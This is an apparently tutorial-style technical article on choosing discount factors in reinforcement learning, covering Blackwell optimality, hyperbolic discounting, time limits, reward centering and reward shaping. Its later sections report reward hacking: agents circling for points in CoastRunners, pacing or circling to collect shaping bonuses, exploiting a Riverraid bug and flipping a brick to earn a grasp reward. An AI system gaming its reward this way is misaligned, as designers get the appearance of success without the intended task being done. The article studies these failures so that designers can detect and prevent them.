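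To find a Blackwell-optimal policy with ordinary methods, one has to know how high γ must be, and researchers have sometimes used the wrong threshold. The safe threshold is the value above which every policy that is best for its γ is also Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik call it the Blackwell discount factor. They illustrate the mistake with three actions, worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The safe threshold here is 0.75, but 0.5 can be mistaken for it because the first action is among the best at every γ from 0.5 upwards. At γ = 0.75 the third action is also worth exactly 1, so an algorithm run at that value might return it, even though it is worse than the first at every higher γ.

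Even in a small task, this threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* with a chain of states. In the ten-state version, the agent can do nothing and earn 0, or accept a reward of −1 for an attempt that needs nine successes in a row, each with a chance of one in ten. A failure sends it back to the start, and nine successes lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Trying becomes worthwhile only when the effective horizon reaches about a billion steps. If each chance were one in a hundred, the horizon would have to be about 10¹⁸ steps.

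Their upper bound for ten-state tasks with whole-number rewards from −1 to 1 and probabilities in tenths corresponds to a horizon of about 1.8 trillion steps. Any γ above the bound is certain to be high enough, but standard algorithms need more computation as the horizon grows. The bound also requires a known limit on the rewards and a known common denominator for the probabilities, and Allamigeon and colleagues note that no bound exists without such assumptions. An agent that learns by trial and error usually doesn't know the probabilities in advance. Finding the same policy at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 is useful evidence that γ is high enough, but it can't rule out another switch at a higher value.

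A designer might not want the Blackwell-optimal policy in the lottery anyway, because it pays for about a billion failed attempts, on average, before it earns anything. For a machine that will run for a year, a more sensible aim is the policy that is best over a year.

### Do the usual reasons for discounting justify a particular γ?

The mathematical reason for discounting is that it keeps the returns of endless tasks finite. Tasks that end don't need discounting for this reason, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes that they may use γ = 1. In an endless task, γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999999 both keep the return finite, so this reason doesn't help in choosing between them.

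Discounting also prevents endless delay. Hutter describes an agent that receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Without discounting, waiting one more step always pays slightly more, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. At γ = 0.9 the best time to act is step 4, and at γ = 0.999 it is step 32. No Blackwell-optimal policy exists, because the best step keeps moving later as γ approaches 1. Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover this task because the state has to include the step number, which makes the number of states infinite.

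Another reason to discount future rewards is that the run might end at any moment. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 1998 analysis by Sozou, who weighted each future reward by the probability that the agent survives to collect it. If the agent survives each step with probability γ, it survives t steps with probability γᵗ, so its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. In continuous time, the risk per unit of time is the hazard rate λ, and γ = e^(−λ).

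If γ is interpreted as the probability of surviving each step, an engineer can check its value against how often the robot fails. At γ = 0.99 and 10 steps a second, the chance of surviving for one minute is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24%, and few robots fail that often. This interpretation also assumes that the risk is constant and outside the agent's control. If a robot can avoid the stairs, the risk of falling down them belongs in the transition probabilities, where the agent can learn to reduce it. If a simulator already ends episodes at random, discounting for the same risk counts it twice.

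The last reason to discount future rewards is that people may prefer good things sooner. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a patient's type 2 diabetes. The patient may want aggressive control of blood sugar before an important event and more conservative control at other times, so the proposed system lets users adjust the discount factor γ without retraining the policy.

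A preference of this kind can justify discounting, but γ has to match it. If one step is a day and γ = 0.99, a complication ten years away has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶, which is a far steeper discount than any patient is likely to endorse. A discount of 3% a year, which is in the range people use for money, corresponds to a daily γ of about 0.99992.

Changing γ during a run can waste steps the agent has already taken. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 passes up a reward of +1 to pursue a reward of +10. When it is 50 steps away, someone lowers γ to 0.9. The +10 is now worth about 0.05, so the agent takes the next +1 it finds instead and earns nothing for the steps it took toward the +10.

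### Why other forms of discounting make an agent reverse its plans

An agent whose discounting isn't exponential can abandon its plans in the same way even when nobody changes its settings. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ for every step of delay. Experiments suggest that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons instead discount hyperbolically, giving a reward delayed by t a weight of about 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens.

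Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day does both:

| Days until the smaller payment | Present value of $1 million | Present value of $1.1 million, one day later |
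| --- | --- | --- |
| 365 | $13,514 | $14,825 |
| 30 | $142,857 | $152,778 |
| 5 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $916,667 |

This person plans for 360 days to wait for the larger payment, but prefers the smaller one when fewer than five days remain, even though the offer has not changed. An exponential discounter compares 1 with 1.1γ every day, so its decision stays the same.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a preference between two rewards as they get closer. Let d(t) be the weight of a reward at delay t. If two rewards are one step apart and the earlier one is t steps away, their relative weight is d(t + 1)/d(t). If this ratio changes with t, there are two reward sizes whose order flips as t shrinks. To rule that out, the ratio must be a constant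 γ, which makes d(t) = γᵗ.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, made a simulated agent reverse its plans even though it knew its environment completely. At any step the agent could take a reward of 4 or start a six-step walk to a reward of 1,000. With exponential discounting, it never departed from its previous plan, whatever the value of γ. With one hyperbolic setting, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one, but it never set off, which the researchers describe as "eternally procrastinating". It earned 792 over 200 steps, while an agent that always walked to the large reward earned 33,000.

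An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and weights each step equally can also put off acting forever. In Hutter's example, the agent receives a reward of (k − 1)/k for acting at step k. If it considers only the current step and the next one, acting on the next step always gives a slightly larger reward, so at every step it plans to act on the next one and never does.

Economists distinguish two ways of dealing with this. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a naive decision-maker, who works out the best plan afresh each time and keeps departing from the previous one. The alternative, which goes back to Strotz, treats the person at each moment as a separate player in a game, who chooses only plans that the later selves will carry out. In the stranger's offer, such a person knows a year ahead that they won't get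 the larger payment unless something forces their later self to wait.

Hyperbolic discounting can look more reasonable when the agent doesn't know how dangerous its environment is. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 50% per step or zero. The probability of surviving one step is 75%, but an agent that has survived one step has an 83% chance of surviving the next, and after two steps the figure is 90%. Survival is evidence that the environment is safe. Sozou showed that if the hazard rate itself has an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving to time t is

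∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

which is exactly the hyperbolic curve.

This justifies the shape of the curve as the agent sees it at the start, but not the reversal. An agent that has survived to time s should update its estimate of the risk, and the weight of a reward t steps later becomes (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)). With k = 0.2, after 365 days without a broken promise, one more day reduces the value of the payment by only 0.3%, so the agent keeps to its plan and waits. The reversal happens only if the agent starts again from 1/(1 + kt) each day instead of updating its estimate.

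Fedus and colleagues build an agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting by training many value functions, each with its own γ, and combining them. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that a policy for hyperbolic discounting should depend on time as well as state. If the policy depends only on the state, the agent has to act the same way every time it returns to that state, even if the best plan from the start would have it act differently on the second visit.

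Strotz's result covers only weights that depend on the delay, so other weightings can also be consistent. A designer can instead make the weight depend on the time step at which the reward arrives, as Leike does. The reward at step k then has the same weight whenever the agent evaluates it. With weights proportional to 1/k², for example, the agent's horizon grows with its age. Hutter finds this natural and suggests that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

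The drawback is that the agent is short-sighted early on. Lamont and colleagues gave their agent weights of this kind, and it always kept to its previous plan. But for about the first 100 steps it took only the small reward. It then alternated between the two rewards, and only later did it walk to the large one every time. It earned 15,412, less than half of what was available.

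## Setting the discount factor in a working learner

Engineers often train an agent with a lower γ than the one that matches how far ahead they want it to look, because algorithms tend to learn faster and more reliably that way. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats the two values as separate parameters. The evaluation γ is part of the task and determines how to score a finished policy, while the planning γ is part of the algorithm and can be tuned like a learning rate.

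Confusing the training γ with the evaluation γ causes trouble. In the hazard fork from the previous section, an agent trained at γ = 0.5 goes right, and more training won't make it go left, even if the evaluation γ is 0.9. Engineers should therefore score every run with the evaluation γ, whichever γ they trained it with. If they score each run with its training γ instead, the same behaviour can score ten times as much at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

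### Why learning gets harder as γ approaches 1

Most algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, or updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. The update target is r + γV(s′), so any error in V(s′) enters the target multiplied by γ. If an algorithm has an exact model of the task and updates every state in one sweep, each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. This property, called contraction, guarantees that the estimates converge. As γ approaches 1, the guaranteed reduction in error per sweep approaches zero.

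The return also gets noisier with a longer horizon, because it sums more random rewards. If each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the return has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²).

| γ | Sweeps that guarantee a tenfold cut in error | Standard deviation of the return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | about 22 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | about 229 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | about 2,301 | 22.4 |

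Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values, converged more slowly with higher values of γ and learned worse policies with lower ones.

### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

With limited data, a low γ can also improve the final policy. Jiang and colleagues study an agent that estimates the task's transition probabilities from a few observations and then plans as if the estimates were exact. A higher γ makes the agent plan further ahead, which gives it more chances to exploit errors in its estimates. This is overfitting, as when a statistical model with too many parameters fits the noise in its data.

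One way to compare discount factors is to count the policies that could be optimal when the rewards are fixed but the transition probabilities can vary. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises. With ten states and two actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, provided that the largest immediate reward is not the same in every state.

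The policy's loss, measured with the evaluation γ, is then with probability 1 − δ at most

(γₑ − γ)Rₘₐₓ / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n ),

where γₑ is the evaluation γ, Rₘₐₓ the largest reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions, N the number of policies that could be best, and n the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and it disappears when γ = γₑ. The second is the cost of inaccurate estimates, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound therefore favours a higher γ as data accumulates. It says little about the actual size of the loss. For ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1, γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and 50 observations, it allows a loss of more than 140 at 95% confidence, although no policy can lose more than 100.

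Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and an evaluation γ of 0.99. For each task, they gave the planner datasets of between 5 and 50 runs of ten random steps, with 1,000 datasets of each size. On average, the best planning γ lay between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. These values give an effective horizon of about two or three steps, compared with 100 for the evaluation γ.

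These tasks probably favour short horizons more than most tasks do. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice fade quickly. In a maze with an exit 20 steps away, a γ of 0.5 would shrink the exit's reward to about a millionth of its size, and estimation errors would easily hide it.

An engineer can choose the planning γ by cross-validation, using each candidate γ to plan on two thirds of the data and the evaluation γ to score the resulting policy in a model built from the remaining third. In the random tasks, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size. A fixed γ of 0.3 did badly with plenty of data, and 0.99 did badly with little. However, a model built from a small validation set can contain too little randomness, which makes short-sighted policies look better than they are.

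Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, find a related effect in agents that learn values without building a model. The bootstrapping update is proportional to the difference between the target and the current estimate, and simple algebra rewrites that difference as

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s) ].

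Apart from the last term, the right-hand side is an ordinary update at the higher γₑ, with slightly larger rewards and a slightly smaller learning rate. The last term pulls every estimate towards zero, with strength 0.1 × V(s) when γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99. Statisticians call this kind of pull regularisation and use it to keep a model from producing extreme estimates from little data.

Amit and colleagues tested different discount factors (γ) on simulated robots with TD3, a neural-network algorithm, using at most 200,000 training steps. They trained 20 agents per setting and scored them by undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 worked best at 200,000 steps, and lower values usually did better with less data. Results varied widely between robots, so they recommend searching for the best γ separately for each environment and amount of data.

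In small grid tasks, a lower γ reduced errors most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent took a long time to move through them all. But a low γ also tends to do more harm when the agent moves slowly between states, because its choices have longer-lasting effects. The tests measured the accuracy of value estimates, so they don't show which effect matters more for the policy.

### Raising γ during training

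If the best γ rises with the amount of data, it makes sense to start with a low γ and raise it during training. Prokhorov and Wunsch used such a schedule in 1997. Amit and colleagues note that OpenAI later used a similar one to train OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame at 30 frames per second, or 7.5 times a second. A 45-minute game therefore had about 20,000 steps. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the system's γ as 1 − 1/6300, an effective horizon of 6,300 steps, or 840 seconds of play. The table compares this with two shorter horizons at the same action rate.

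| Effective horizon | γ per step | Half-life in game time | Weight at the start of a reward 45 minutes later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 2.1 minutes | 0.00003% |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 4.2 minutes | 0.055% |
| 840 seconds (OpenAI Five) | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 4.0% |

With a horizon of 840 seconds instead of 360, a win at the end of a typical game counts about 70 times as much in the return calculated at the start. Training updated the network using stretches of only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, so it relied on bootstrapped values to carry information about later events back to earlier moves.

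OpenAI Five shows that a discount schedule can work at large scale, but not how much the schedule contributed, because the team also changed the rewards, the inputs and the network during ten months of training. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they set many details without full tests. A drawback of raising γ is that it changes the scale of the values the network has to predict. If an agent earns +1 per step, the correct value of its situation is 2,700 when the horizon is 360 seconds and 6,300 when it is 840 seconds. The value network has to learn the new scale while it is still learning which actions are better.

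Samiei and colleagues learn values at several discount factors and train a small network to weight them in each state, which avoids having to choose a schedule. In their grid worlds, the best single horizon was 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered rewards and 128 steps for a task with a distant jackpot. When the agent switched between tasks, the mixture earned about as much reward as the best single γ. But in five runs of the jackpot task, the network gave more weight to poor discount factors, so the method isn't yet a reliable way to find the right γ.

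### Time limits that are not real endings

Training code usually stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task would continue, so that the agent sees more varied situations. The code then has to decide whether any value lies beyond the cut-off. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. In a game with a clock, the limit is part of the task, so nothing after it counts and the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit is only a training device, the correct target is

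- r, when the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls;
- r + γV(s′), at every other step, including a time-out.

A common mistake is to use the reward r alone as the target at time-outs. Suppose a robot with a steady gait earns +1 per step at γ = 0.99, so its true value is 100. In the middle of an episode the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but at a time-out the faulty code uses 1. The robot's state may be the same in both cases, so its estimated value settles between 1 and 100.

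Pardo and colleagues compared the options in a grid with a reward of 50 at one goal, 20 at another, and -1 for each move. Episodes lasted three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent given the remaining time as input stayed still if both goals were out of reach. The agent with the corrected target learned to head for the goal with the reward of 50, although no training episode was long enough for it to get there from the far side of the grid.

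They also trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of no more than 300 steps. With the corrected target, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When the time limit was part of the task and the robot was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gains distance before the limit, but the robot falls if the run continues.

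One warning sign of the mistake is a learning curve that flattens just as the agent becomes good enough to reach the time limit regularly. The mistake can also make learning sensitive to the size of the replay buffer, a store of past steps that many algorithms reuse, because time-outs happen in different states as the agent improves and the old targets become misleading. In one grid task, correcting the target almost removed the effect of buffer size.

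### The discount that policy-gradient code leaves out

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, that direction is

E[ Σ γᵗ ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ],

where ψ is the parameter change that makes action Aₜ more likely in state Sₜ. Discounting enters twice. Q discounts the rewards that follow an action, and the outer factor γᵗ reduces the weight of actions that come late in the episode. Most code leaves out the outer factor. At γ = 0.99 it would give step 500 a weight of only 0.7%, so the agent would learn very little from the later parts of long episodes.

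In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. None included the outer factor, and only one of the eight original papers mentioned the omission. They also proved that the simplified update need not be the gradient of any function, so it may not maximize any single quantity. For a true gradient, the first parameter's effect on the second's update must equal the second parameter's effect on the first's. In their two-step example, one effect is γ times the other.

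In a second example, an agent has one parameter, which sets the same probability of choosing action 1 in every state. Always choosing action 1 earns 1, −2 and 100 in successive steps, and always choosing action 2 earns −1, 2 and −100. At γ = 0 the correct update uses only the first reward, where action 1 is better by 2. The simplified update also counts the immediate reward in the second state, where action 2 is better by 4. Training therefore moves towards always choosing action 2, the worst policy on both the discounted and the undiscounted return. Nota and Thomas point out that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 in longer tasks.

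Their revised version of October 2026 limits the theorem to the average update from fresh episodes. The theorem doesn't cover complete algorithms such as PPO (used to train OpenAI Five), which change the update in other ways. Why methods without the outer factor work well in practice is still an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the simplified update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. This seems the best way to understand most existing code, since designers rarely want late steps to matter less. Restoring γᵗ makes sense only if they do. Otherwise, the error is describing the code as maximising the discounted return.

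### Does discounting define a goal in tasks that never end?

In an episodic task, the designer can compare any two policies by their expected return from the start. In a continuing task, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, the start eventually stops mattering. Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue that discounting doesn't define a proper objective in such tasks for an agent that uses a neural network (*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, 2019).

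A policy is optimal, by the usual definition, if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. A network of limited size may not be able to represent it. Of the policies the network can represent, one may be better in some states and another in others, so choosing between them requires a weight for each state.

A natural weight is d(s), the share of time that the policy spends in state s in the long run. To find the average value J under these weights, let r(s) be the expected reward in state s and P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. Substituting the Bellman equation for V(s) gives

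J = Σ d(s)V(s) = Σ d(s)r(s) + γ Σ [ Σ d(s)P(s, s′) ] V(s′),

where the inner sum runs over s and the sum outside the brackets over s′. The first term on the right is the average reward per step, r̄. The expression in brackets is the share of time in which the agent arrives in s′, which in the long run equals d(s′). The second term is therefore γJ, so J = r̄ + γJ and

J = r̄ / (1 − γ).

For any γ below 1, the policy with the highest J is thus the one with the highest average reward, so the choice of γ does not affect which policy is best.

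Ordinary algorithms don't maximise J, however. They compare discounted values in each state separately, so γ still affects what they learn. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a fork where going left pays 1 immediately and going right pays 2 after five steps. Suppose that both routes return to the fork after five steps and that the right one pays on the fifth. At γ = 0.5 the values are:

| Route | Average reward per step | Value at the fork | Value averaged over the route |
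| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

The agent chooses at the fork, so it goes right only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires γ above 0.84. Going right earns twice as much reward per step at every γ.

An engineer can raise γ until the policy is Blackwell optimal, but rarely knows the required γ, and learning becomes less stable as γ approaches 1. Weighting states by how often the agent starts in them gives a proper objective and suits training that repeatedly resets the agent. In a continuing task, though, it favours the first moments of a run that may last for years. Some tasks contain real discounting, such as an interest rate or a constant risk of shutdown, and for these average reward is the wrong goal.

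Naik and colleagues accept that discounting may have a place inside an algorithm, and their argument doesn't show that discounted algorithms perform badly. Their case is strongest against engineers who tune γ in a continuing task and then use the tuned value to define success.

### Average-reward methods and reward centering

Average-reward methods remove γ and value each state by the expected sum of the differences between later rewards and the average reward, Σ(R − r̄). Schwartz proposed the first such reinforcement learning algorithm in 1993. Dewanto and Gallagher point out two drawbacks. Without γ, the basic method of repeated sweeps may not converge. Average reward is also unaffected by rewards the agent receives only a limited number of times, so it can't distinguish the two branches of the hazard fork.

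*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) applies the average-reward approach to formal rules about endless behaviour, such as returning to a location again and again. Its method was more effective in continuing tasks than methods based on discounting. The guarantees of average-reward methods usually require that the agent can get from any state to any other, or something close to it, which isn't true of a robot that can break beyond repair.

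Reward centering keeps γ but subtracts the average reward from every reward. Naik, Wan and colleagues demonstrate the effect in *Reward Centering* (2024) on a loop of three states, A, B and C. Moving from A to B earns a reward of 3 and the other moves earn 0, so the average reward is 1.

| γ | Ordinary values of A, B and C | Values after centering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
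| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

The ordinary values in each row average 1/(1 − γ), as the identity requires. At γ = 0.99, the network has to learn a shared offset of 100 before it can reliably detect differences of about 1. Centering removes the offset. The remaining values barely change with γ, so it should be easier to raise γ during training.

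The agent has to estimate the average reward as it learns. The simplest method updates a running estimate R̄ after each reward, R̄ ← R̄ + β(R − R̄), and uses R − R̄ + γV(s′) as the target. In a seven-state test, this method reduced errors much faster than ordinary learning, especially at γ = 0.99, but its final error was slightly higher because the estimate kept fluctuating.

The simple method can fail when the agent learns about one policy while following another. In one test, the policy being learned about earned 0.25 per step, but the policy collecting the data earned about 0.5. The running estimate R̄ rose from zero towards 0.5, so the value errors fell as R̄ neared 0.25 and rose sharply after it passed. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.25 in R̄ shifts every value by 25, as much as not centering would. Naik and colleagues fix this by updating R̄ with the same error that updates the values,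 which corrects for the difference between the policies.

Q-learning with reward centering kept its performance on a queue-management task as γ approached 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) extended the tests to neural-network algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. Centering raised one algorithm's reward rate on the robot tasks by about 11% on average. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) builds on the idea for cooperative driving.

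Centering rewards by subtracting their average doesn't change which policy is best in continuing tasks, but it can in episodic tasks. An agent that earns +1 per step for balancing a pole would receive 0 per step after centering, so keeping the pole up would earn no more than letting it fall.

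## Adding intermediate rewards by hand, and how they fail

An agent that almost never reaches its goal learns slowly at any γ, so designers often add a shaping reward for progress. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) did this for an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In the first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

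Circling can earn more reward for progress than riding straight to the goal. Suppose each metre of progress earns 1 and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. Half of each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and earns 60, and the other half takes it back without a penalty. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 for progress. The circling agent passes that total on its 17th lap, after a little over 3 kilometres. Circling is also easier, because a bicycle is very stable in circles of the right size.

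### The same failure in four states

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the shaping reward. In a lecture on their paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle's problem to a corridor of four states with a goal at the right-hand end. The last move into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each of the three earlier moves to the right. Those moves now give 2 and a move back still gives −1, so stepping forward and back gives 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more than any goal reward, however large.

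With discounting, the outcome depends on γ. An agent that paces between the first two states receives 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, so its return is

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²).

Walking to the goal returns 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³.

| γ | Pacing at the start | Walking to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 103.0 |
| 0.995 | 100.8 | 104.5 |
| 0.999 | 500.8 | 105.7 |

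Making the agent more far-sighted therefore causes the failure. At γ = 0.99 the best policy finishes in four moves, but at γ = 0.999 the best policy is to walk to the last state before the goal and pace there forever, which returns about 504. On the task reward alone, the same behaviour returns −1,000, compared with 97 for finishing.

The agent switches to pacing at a γ of about 0.995. A loop that earns an average of g per step is worth roughly g/(1 − γ), or g times the effective horizon. Here g is 0.5, so pacing becomes worth more than the goal reward of 100 once the horizon exceeds about 200 steps. Raising the goal reward to 1,000 only moves the switch to a horizon of about 2,000 steps. Lowering the bonus below 2 makes the loop's net reward negative, but only because each step carries a penalty of 1. Without that penalty, any bonus for going forward would make the loop's net reward positive.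 Subtracting 3 for each move back also removes the incentive to pace, and the next section develops this idea into a general method.

The clearest sign of pacing in a training log is episode length, which rises to the time limit and stays there. When an agent is learning to reach the goal, its episodes get shorter.

### Bonuses the agent can collect repeatedly

The soccer agent from the first section, which earned a bonus for touching the ball, falls into the same kind of loop. Parr (2024) describes in the university lecture *Shaping* how it "vibrates" next to the ball without ever trying to score. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, a touch bonus of 0.02 collected on every step adds up to a discounted return of 2, twice the value of the goal. In the log, touches per episode would rise while goals stayed near zero.

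The best-known case is the boat-racing agent from the first section. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route and no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Its agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

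DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That description fits the game's design better than the training run, because OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward and did not add a bonus to an existing task reward. In the corridor, a designer can delete the bonus and still have the reward of 100 for finishing, but deleting the targets in CoastRunners would leave no reward, so someone would first have to write one for finishing the race.

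Counting finished races or watching a minute of video would have revealed the problem, but the learning curve alone looked like a success because it ended 20% above human players. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) mention loops in several other games. Agents playing Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist repeated a path that kept giving small rewards, and a Pong agent with a learned reward hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

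### Conditions the agent meets literally

A shaping reward needs a condition that a computer can check, such as the height of a brick, and an agent may meet the condition without doing what the designer had in mind. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the agent made no progress, so the researchers added rewards for the earlier stages:

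| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | The fingers are around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

During the design of these rewards, one agent learned to flip the brick over because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. If that point was on the underside, for example, flipping the brick would raise the point without a grasp. In another version, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking.

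Pan and colleagues saw agents satisfy a reward literally in a different way in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. With the plane stopped, these agents had little to crash into and no need to shoot, so they earned a high reward.

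If an agent earns the grasping reward without learning a proper grasp, a log that records each stage separately shows the grasping reward rising early while the stacking reward stays at zero. The curves look the same when the agent has learned a proper grasp but finds stacking hard, so the designer needs video to tell the two cases apart. A bug like the one in Riverraid may show up as a sudden jump in reward, because the agent needs no further skill to exploit the bug after finding it.

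### Subgoals that crowd out the goal

Another arm grasped the brick but didn't stack it. Popov and colleagues explain that the agent would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. With the rewards in the table, stacking is the better policy, because holding the brick for a whole episode earns at most 37.5 and stacking it by step 50 earns at least 100.

An agent that hasn't yet learned to stack often drops the brick, so it faces a different choice. If a dropped brick earns nothing for the rest of the episode, letting go gives a higher expected return only when more than one attempt in four succeeds. An agent that succeeds less often learns to hold on, and then gets no practice at stacking. A shaping reward can therefore block learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

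The learning curves show where this happens. When the researchers added only the grasping reward to the stacking reward, agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. When they also added the reaching reward, agents learned to grasp much faster but did not progress further. Agents learned the full task only when the reward also varied smoothly with distance, rising from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached the other one. A designer can calculate beforehand how much reward each subgoal earns over an episode. Here, a curve that flattens a little below 37.5 would suggest that the agent is holding the brick until time runs out.

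Popov and colleagues also eliminated the need for intermediate rewards by starting each training episode at a random point along a successful run from a controller they had trained earlier. Agents then learned from the stacking reward alone within a million steps, or less than an hour of experience on 16 robots. With intermediate rewards and ordinary starting positions, learning took up to 10 million steps. However, this method requires a person or an earlier controller that can already do the task.

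A reward for a subgoal can also make the wrong policy the best one. Parr gives the example of an agent that rides a bicycle towards a goal and is rewarded for staying balanced. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 0.1 per step adds up to a discounted return of 100 if the agent never falls. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do better by riding in circles, even with no reward for approaching the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. Adjusting the relative sizes of the rewards for balancing and for reaching the goal could fix this, but Parr warns that it is tricky in practice.

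### What a hackable proxy is, and what the theorem leaves open

A shaped reward is a proxy for the task reward, so it is hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the word, if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The corridor's shaped reward is hackable even at γ = 0.99, where it leads to the right behaviour:

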